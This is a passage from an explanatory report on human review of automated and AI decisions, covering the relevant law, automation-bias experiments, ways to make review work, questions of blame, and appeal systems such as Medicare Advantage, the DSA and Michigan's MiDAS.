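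These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps an old model unchanged might never have to comply with Article 14.

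### British and American law

Britain has moved away from the EU's general prohibition. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force in February 2026, organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect a person if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information.

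The Act treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can further define what counts as meaningful. The standard is much lower for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the rules if the process merely gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the general test. A reviewer should consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision before it applies to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count, and neither does a bank's review of an automatic credit limit decision if it happens only after the customer challenges it. The ICO also says that ad hoc spot-checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks still have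 no human involvement. By this standard, the lender's random sample would be a sensible precaution, but it would not change the legal status of the other 94,050 released decisions.

One of the ICO's criteria, that reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, is difficult to apply to opaque systems. If understanding the logic means knowing why the system produced a particular output, no reviewer of an opaque system could meet the criterion. A more workable reading is that reviewers should know in general how the system operates and where it tends to fail. The final guidance may settle the point, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

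An American federal rule selects cases for review by their outcome. It covers Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own Medicare insurance. Under section 422.566 of the federal Medicare regulations, a plan that expects to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, wholly or in part, must first have a physician or another suitably qualified health professional review the request. This duty applies whether the initial refusal came from software or a clerk, and however confident the software was. Approvals do not need this review; a wrongful one costs the insurer money but does not leave a patient without treatment.

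## How well reviewers catch errors

In the lender's case, review cut the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,160, assuming staff corrected 70% of the errors in the cases they reviewed. In some experiments, reviewers correct a much smaller share, and sometimes they add new errors.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers who cannot learn a system's reasons need evidence other than its output to judge a case, such as the document that a Danish case worker can check for a signature. A reviewer who sees only a risk score can only accept it or guess. Reviewers also need the competence to interpret the evidence, time to read it, and the authority to overrule the system without fear for their jobs.

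Organisations often assume that these conditions hold. In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS lists twelve common assumptions that it considers flawed, with an example of each. Six of them are:

| Flawed assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but frequently followed it |
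| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 had no power to change how the regulator applied it |
| Reviewers can override the system in practice | Advisers in Polish job centres had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts partner violence |
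| Reviewers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Reviewers want to prevent harm | Australian welfare staff had targets for the number of debt notices they issued, and many processed them without proper review |

The other six are that systems stay within the conditions their designers expected, that they hand difficult cases to a person, that automation does not influence human judgement, that people and machines work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The EDPS chose its cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how often review fails, which experiments measure better.

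### Following wrong advice and missing what was not flagged

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an *error of commission* when she follows a wrong output, and an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

The best-known test of the first kind is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

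| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the twelve images wrong. But every image came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how well the radiologists would have rated them without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the researchers had made up the system, that it was wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it does not reliably show how often this happens at work.

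Experience sometimes gives reviewers more protection against AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

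Reviewers find it harder to notice what an AI has missed, because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed they also looked at those images slightly less closely.

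The tool's false alarms did not have the same harmful effect. Readers using the tool cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The tool gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured them.

The result matters for Robbins's cardiac-arrest detector because its misses do no extra harm only if handlers listen just as carefully when no alert appears. The mammogram readers looked less carefully, even though they were specialists who knew researchers were testing them.

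People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even without automation. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good AI system face the same conditions, since nearly everything they check is right.

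### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also spoil outputs that were right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *q* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)s

Suppose that 2% of the lender's outputs are wrong and its reviewers correct 70% of those errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs, the error rate falls only to about 1.6%. If they wrongly change 2%, it rises to about 2.6%, which is worse than having no review. Review is much safer among the low-confidence cases, where 24% of the outputs are wrong, because the same reviewers could wrongly change about 22% of the correct outputs before they added more errors than they removed.

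Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

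Yet the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Both results are possible because people tend to compromise between their own estimate and the advice:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight *w* of about 0.44. With that weight, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%. If the true figure were 24%, her estimate would be only five points too high, but it would fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

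Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 of 560 cases). The 560 cases include some where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice could have done harm. But some experts might have changed their minds over two weeks without any AI.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

A reviewer needs to be more sceptical of bad outputs than of good ones. The European Commission's research centre tested this in a large experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

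The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

In Italy and Germany, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided without a model, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

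The professionals followed the generic models, which were discriminatory, as readily as the fair ones. Those who decided without a model tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with a fair model, while the generic models led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals distrusted both kinds of model about equally, so their scepticism did not protect the applicants who needed it.

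Participants also had a financial reason to follow the generic models. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and in the researchers' tests the generic models were over 91% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment therefore tested reviewers whose incentives conflicted with the purpose of the review, as they may in a real bank.

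Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments covering a wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI generally did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions.

### Where reviewers did better

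Judges seem to resist automated advice rather than defer to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and concluded that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly strict decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendation. In Virginia, such a tool's influence declined over time.

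However, frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Most of these tools are simple formulas based on a few known factors, such as age and criminal record, so the findings may not apply to opaque systems.

A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm they overrode. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

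Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible neglect or abuse and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores, which created a rare natural test of whether staff would catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

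The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with almost 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the images with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal practice, and reduced reading work by 44%.

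Those figures could have hidden a problem if radiologists were missing more dangerous cancers that the software had not marked. The final results, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore include cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these in the AI group and 93 in the other, which it describes as 12% fewer.

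A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. That range met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Screening also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms.

MASAI measured how well screening with the software worked overall, not how often radiologists corrected the software. Its results are compatible with Chen's findings because radiologists may find fewer of the cancers that the software misses and still find more in total, if the software misses few. A woman whose cancer the software misses may still be worse off.

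### What separates success from failure

Reviewers seem to do best when checking an output is much easier than producing it. In breast screening, the software marks part of an image and the radiologist looks there, but a diagnosis is harder to check. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctors could not easily tell when to accept the model's answer. The trial did not test this explanation.

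It also matters whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks. The Allegheny staff had spoken to the caller, while the professionals in the Commission's experiment had exactly the same facts as the models. A reviewer with no extra information can still catch obvious errors but has little basis for correcting subtle ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance when people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better. This is a problem for anyone relying on review, because organisations usually adopt AI expecting it to do better than their staff. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed the same problem in 1983, when operators had to monitor machines that had taken over their jobs because the machines did them better.

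Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI into colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

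### Fast approval

Even a competent reviewer can catch few errors in a second or two. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on Cigna, an American health insurer whose software compared each bill's treatment code with a list of accepted diagnoses. This was rule-based software, not AI. When the codes did not match, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the refusal. According to company records ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

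Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process covered common, low-cost tests and procedures and took place after treatment, so it denied nobody care. Patients sued, alleging that the doctors had not carried out the medical review that the law requires. The timing data alone do not show how many of the refusals were wrong, but they do show that the doctors could not have read the patients' files and so could not have caught any error that only the file would reveal.

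In Australia, official targets had a similar effect. The EDPS reports that staff on Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, had the power and understanding to override it, but managers rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

People who use coding agents face a milder version of the problem many times a day. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests, and warned that constant requests lead people to stop paying attention. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful. The approval rate does not show what share of harmful requests users refuse, which is the measure of how well they catch errors.

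As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving every step to monitoring. A separate Anthropic analysis from 2026 found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Monitoring may be a better use of attention if the steps are reversible.

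Boredom can wear reviewers down even without pressure from managers. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more interesting, and tutors liked seeing one another's comments. Neither change removed their doubt about whether the work mattered, since the university used their feedback only once to update the assistant.

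### Remedies

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output should stop them from starting with its answer. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who first had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. The method suits reviewers who are good at the task alone, and it takes longer because they have to work through every case themselves.

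*Planted errors* are wrong outputs that an organisation deliberately mixes in with the real ones. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If the lender planted 100 errors among its reviewers' files and they caught 70, their true catch rate on similar errors would probably be between about 60% and 78%. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. It gives them feedback too, which participants in the Commission's experiment said they lacked. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

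The lender has to withdraw every planted decision before it reaches an applicant, and the lender can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. A reviewer who catches every impossible income may still miss a plausible income that belongs to someone else.

*Protected time* has an uncertain effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts only ten seconds for half of the images. After wrong advice, the experts abandoned 19 correct judgements with the time limit and 19 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. Time pressure seems to have made the mistakes larger rather than more frequent, though 38 cases are too few to be sure. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a long queue of files. Reviewers still need protected time when the evidence is in a file that takes several minutes to read.

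A second reader helps if they make different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. If the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, because the same wrong output misled them both, the total is 76%. One way to keep judgements independent is to hide them from each other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore add a warning but could not reassure the radiologists before they had judged the case themselves, and this arrangement performed better than conventional reading.

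The same precaution applies to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's signature may just follow the colleague.

Training does not remove the problem either. In another trial in the same review, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions available. Doctors who received suggestions with serious mistakes planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

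### Do explanations help reviewers?

The evidence so far suggests that the explanations now available often increase reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. Opacity would be a serious obstacle to human review if explanations made reviewers much better at finding errors.

The professionals in the Commission's experiment were given explanations showing how much each of an applicant's details had raised or lowered the grade. Those using a generic model could see that it discriminated, adding marks for being a man and deducting them for being a woman, but they followed it as readily as the others followed a fair model. Participants had no clear instructions about when to override the model, and they lost money if they chose a weaker applicant.

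Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimates came with highlighted cells and comparison images. The experts' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident. That study did not test the explanations separately from the estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues did compare experiments with and without explanations, and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

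Many of these explanations are approximations that a second program calculates after the system produces its output. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. The results therefore do not rule out a benefit from accurate explanations, which an opaque system by definition cannot reliably provide. Reviewers may get more help from aids that direct them to something they can check themselves, such as a mark on a mammogram or the line in a bank statement where an income figure came from. These aids provide evidence about the case without explaining why the system reached its answer.

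### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer misses an error, people may blame her for a failure she had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

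The Uber crash fits this description in part. American investigators found that the driver was too distracted to act in time, and that Uber's system did not do enough to make sure drivers were watching. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control over the outcome, since an attentive driver might have braked. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that hardly ever needs help, a task people are known to do badly.

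Doctors may be in a similar position. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. In September 2026 the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Nobody has yet established that AI caused the harm in those cases.

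The legal scholar Ben Green takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. He also argued that these policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. A lender could likewise defend a faulty model by answering every complaint by saying that a person signed the decision.

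One reply is that the objection applies to badly arranged review. Gaube and colleagues agree that poor arrangements give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing the work explicitly, so that one person checks individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many of them, and a third enforces the rules. If a reviewer then has three minutes for a file that takes ten, whoever set the schedule is responsible for the failure. This works only if somebody records how much time reviewers have and how often they overrule the system.

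Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to object. The lender could meet a similar standard by publishing how many planted errors its reviewers catch. If they caught only 20%, the lender could no longer present their signatures as a safeguard.

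Individual reviewers can protect themselves to some extent by recording why they accepted or rejected an output, as Sokol recommends, and by giving reasons other than the fact that the system produced it. If the system is opaque, those reasons have to come from the case itself. A reviewer who can find none is not in a position to review the decision, and needs a way to say so without approving it.

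## Appeals, new decisions and repair

When reviewers miss an error, it takes effect, and the operator may never learn of it unless someone affected objects. An *appeal* is a decision subject's request that someone make the decision again or reverse it. Decision subjects often appeal without knowing the system's reasons.

### From notice to repair

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. Most envisaged much the same process as for human decisions, in which the person learns of the decision and of the right to contest it, finds a way to do so, and receives a review and a new outcome. In practice, it also matters what happens to the first decision in the meantime and to similar cases afterwards.

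According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires a service that restricts a user's post or account to send the user a notice stating what it restricted, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to seek redress. Even a complete notice doesn't help the user appeal if it arrives after the deadline.

The person then needs a *channel*, such as a form, a phone number or a tribunal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many could find no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that the platform never replied. Courts are another channel, but cost, delay and unfamiliarity with the law keep many people from using them.

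*Suspension* of the decision protects people while they wait. In 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency promised to keep delaying the collection of alleged fraud debts during an appeal, according to the State of Michigan (2017). Without the delay, the state could take someone's wages before she won her appeal. Suspending the refusal of an operation would mean performing the operation, so the patient's main protection is a fast decision.

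The *new decision* has to come from someone with the power to change the first one. People readily defer to an answer they have already seen, so a reviewer with the same file and output may repeat the mistake. Fresh evidence, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter, gives the reviewer another basis for deciding. The operator's staff can reverse a decision fastest, but they are judging their employer. Outside bodies are more independent but may lack the file or the power to enforce a ruling.

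A successful appeal should also lead to a *remedy*. Reversing the refusal gives the shopkeeper her loan, but she would also need compensation for the lease she lost while she waited.

The last step is *correction of similar cases*. If an appeal reveals that the lender's software recorded a month's pay as a year's income, everyone with the same error in their file needs a correction, including those who never complained. Operators can easily skip this step because the one person who noticed the error now has what she wanted.

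### The share of errors that appeals correct

Three probabilities determine how many wrongful refusals an appeal system puts right:

share put right = P(told) × P(appeals, if told and wronged) × P(succeeds, if wronged and appealing)

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. It properly notifies 90% of them, 10% of those appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed. Since 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, appeals correct 72 of the 1,000 refusals, or about 7%. The other 928 people remain wrongly refused, even though most appeals succeeded.

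| Change to the system | Wrongful refusals put right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| The lender tells everyone | 80 |
| Every wronged person who appeals succeeds | 90 |
| Twice as many wronged people appeal | 144 |

Perfect reviewers would help only 18 more people, because so few cases reach them. If nothing else improved, about 69% of the wronged people whom the lender notified would have to appeal for half of the wrongful refusals to be corrected.

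The formula assumes that the operator acts on every successful appeal. If it acted on only half of them, the share would fall to 3.6%.

### Medicare Advantage

America's private Medicare Advantage plans require advance approval, called *prior authorisation*, for some treatments. The latest figures come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, and cover six large insurers in 2025. The insurers refused 12% of standard requests, and 67% of the refusals that patients or their doctors appealed were reversed.

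Insurers have to publish only percentages, so the 2025 data do not show how many people appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) does give that figure, for the year before:

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Refused, wholly or partly | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
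| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Reversed, wholly or partly | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

The 67% reversal rate for 2025 covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so the drop from 81% in 2024 does not necessarily mean that insurers became stricter.

Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, so the appeals don't show that about 80% of the other 3.6 million refusals in 2024 were wrong too. A doctor with strong records is more likely to pursue a case than one who had doubts about the treatment, which would make the appealed refusals wrong more often than the rest. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can, and the refusals they received may be wrong just as often.

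The appeals data reveal little about how many of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong. If each reversal counts as an error and each failed appeal as a correct refusal, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. Even 9% may be too high, since KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the required documents.

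Figures from the government's own Medicare programme also suggest that reversal rates depend on who appeals. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals. The equipment refusals may have been worse decisions, or people may have appealed them only when they had very strong cases.

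Nobody outside the companies knows how many Medicare Advantage requests AI systems decide. A qualified health professional must review refusals on medical grounds, but software may still select the requests or propose the refusals. Insurers typically respond within about a day, which KFF thinks partly reflects their use of AI and other technology. A bill in Congress would require them to report how many requests they approve or refuse with such technology.

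These plans also protect against patients giving up. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to appeal again. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers check their refusals more carefully. This may help explain why these insurers reverse a larger share of refusals on appeal than insurers in two other American programmes without automatic review, where the rates are 47% and 43%.

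### The Digital Services Act

Users of online platforms in the EU can complain to the platform for free. They can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose rulings are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

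*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post by Maynard that adds up the platforms' official reports, gives more recent figures. Large platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025, and they reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. These differences could come from the quality of the first decisions, the kinds of people who complain or the generosity of the reviewers, and the totals do not show which.

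Only 14,989 disputes went to an outside body in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. In many of these disputes, nobody outside the platform saw the content, so the high rate may not mean that platforms judge their own decisions far too leniently.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this happens. The centre, one of the certified bodies, made about 10,300 rulings between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them it ruled for the user by default, because the platform had not sent the content. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The problem of missing content was worst for people whose accounts had been suspended. They brought over 5,000 eligible disputes, and the centre received the content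 it needed in fewer than 150.

Platforms may also ignore the rulings. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling content as another body, User Rights, had recommended close to 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in better compliance, but the gap between platforms is too large to dismiss for that reason.

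Platforms submit a record of each moderation decision to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. An August 2026 copy listed 3.7 billion decisions over six months, 42% of them classed as fully automated. Comparing the total number of decisions with the number of complaints suggests that users contest only one or two decisions in every hundred, though the two counts cover different half-years.

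The 42% figure depends on the accuracy of the platforms' own labels. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined records from the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X labelled almost none that way, but it recorded nearly all of its decisions on the day the content appeared, which the paper found implausible for manual work. Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions as fully automated, yet described extensive automated moderation in their separate reports. The appeal totals do not separate automated decisions from human ones, so they cannot show which kind is overturned more often.

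### Who does not appeal

Appeals mostly come from people who were denied something they wanted. Someone who wrongly receives a loan has no reason to complain, at least until they cannot repay it, and someone who wrongly receives a benefit may not know it is a mistake.

A decision about one person can also harm others. If a platform wrongly leaves up a fraudulent advertisement, the advertiser will not appeal, and the victims may not find out until they have lost money. The Digital Services Act partly solves this by letting people who report content challenge a decision to leave it up. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 such disputes and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them, compared with 52% of disputes over removed content. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor the media brought over 1,000 of the disputes about content left up.

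Some people never learn that a decision was made about them. A job seeker cannot contest an algorithm's decision not to show her an advertisement if she doesn't know about it. An applicant whom a model ranks fortieth may assume that thirty-nine others were better. Either may have suffered discrimination without knowing it.

An operator that learned about errors only through appeals would therefore see a biased sample of them. If the lender retrained its model only on successful appeals, the model would learn from wrongful refusals but not from wrongful approvals, and would probably become too lenient. It would also learn more about groups that appeal more often.

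Lyons and colleagues analysed submissions, many of which proposed letting lawyers, community groups or public bodies act for the people affected, or letting those people sue as a group. Some proposed that organisations look for harm themselves. A forum at the accounting firm KPMG wrote that the "onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". These measures are most clearly needed where one fault affects thousands of people.

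### Michigan's fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to automatically accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. MiDAS was rule-based software, not AI. The state later acknowledged that it had imposed large penalties without anyone checking the computer's conclusions first, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

Many of the accusations came from a simple mistake about wages. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other eight weeks. If the agency spreads her pay evenly over the quarter, she seems to have been working for $500 a week while she claimed benefits.

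Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. A successful appeal cleared only the person who brought it and did not stop the software from making the same accusation against others.

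Broader action ended the practice. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the US Department of Labor disallowed wage averaging. The United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several accused people filed a federal lawsuit that did not seek money. WKAR (2017) reported that the lawsuit ended in 2017 with an agreement that, according to the state, made the agency's new practices binding.

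The agency also reopened old cases. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 47.5% of them, according to the State of Michigan (2017). Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) then reported that the agency had reviewed the cases of more than 62,000 people who had not appealed and reversed about 44,000, or 70%. These people got refunds only because the agency reopened their cases.

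This review allows a rare comparison of appealed cases with the rest. Applying the 92% failure rate from appeals to the 62,000 other cases would have predicted about 57,000 reversals, roughly 13,000 more than actually occurred. Different people decided the appeals and the reviews, perhaps by different standards, so the gap may not be due entirely to which cases were appealed.

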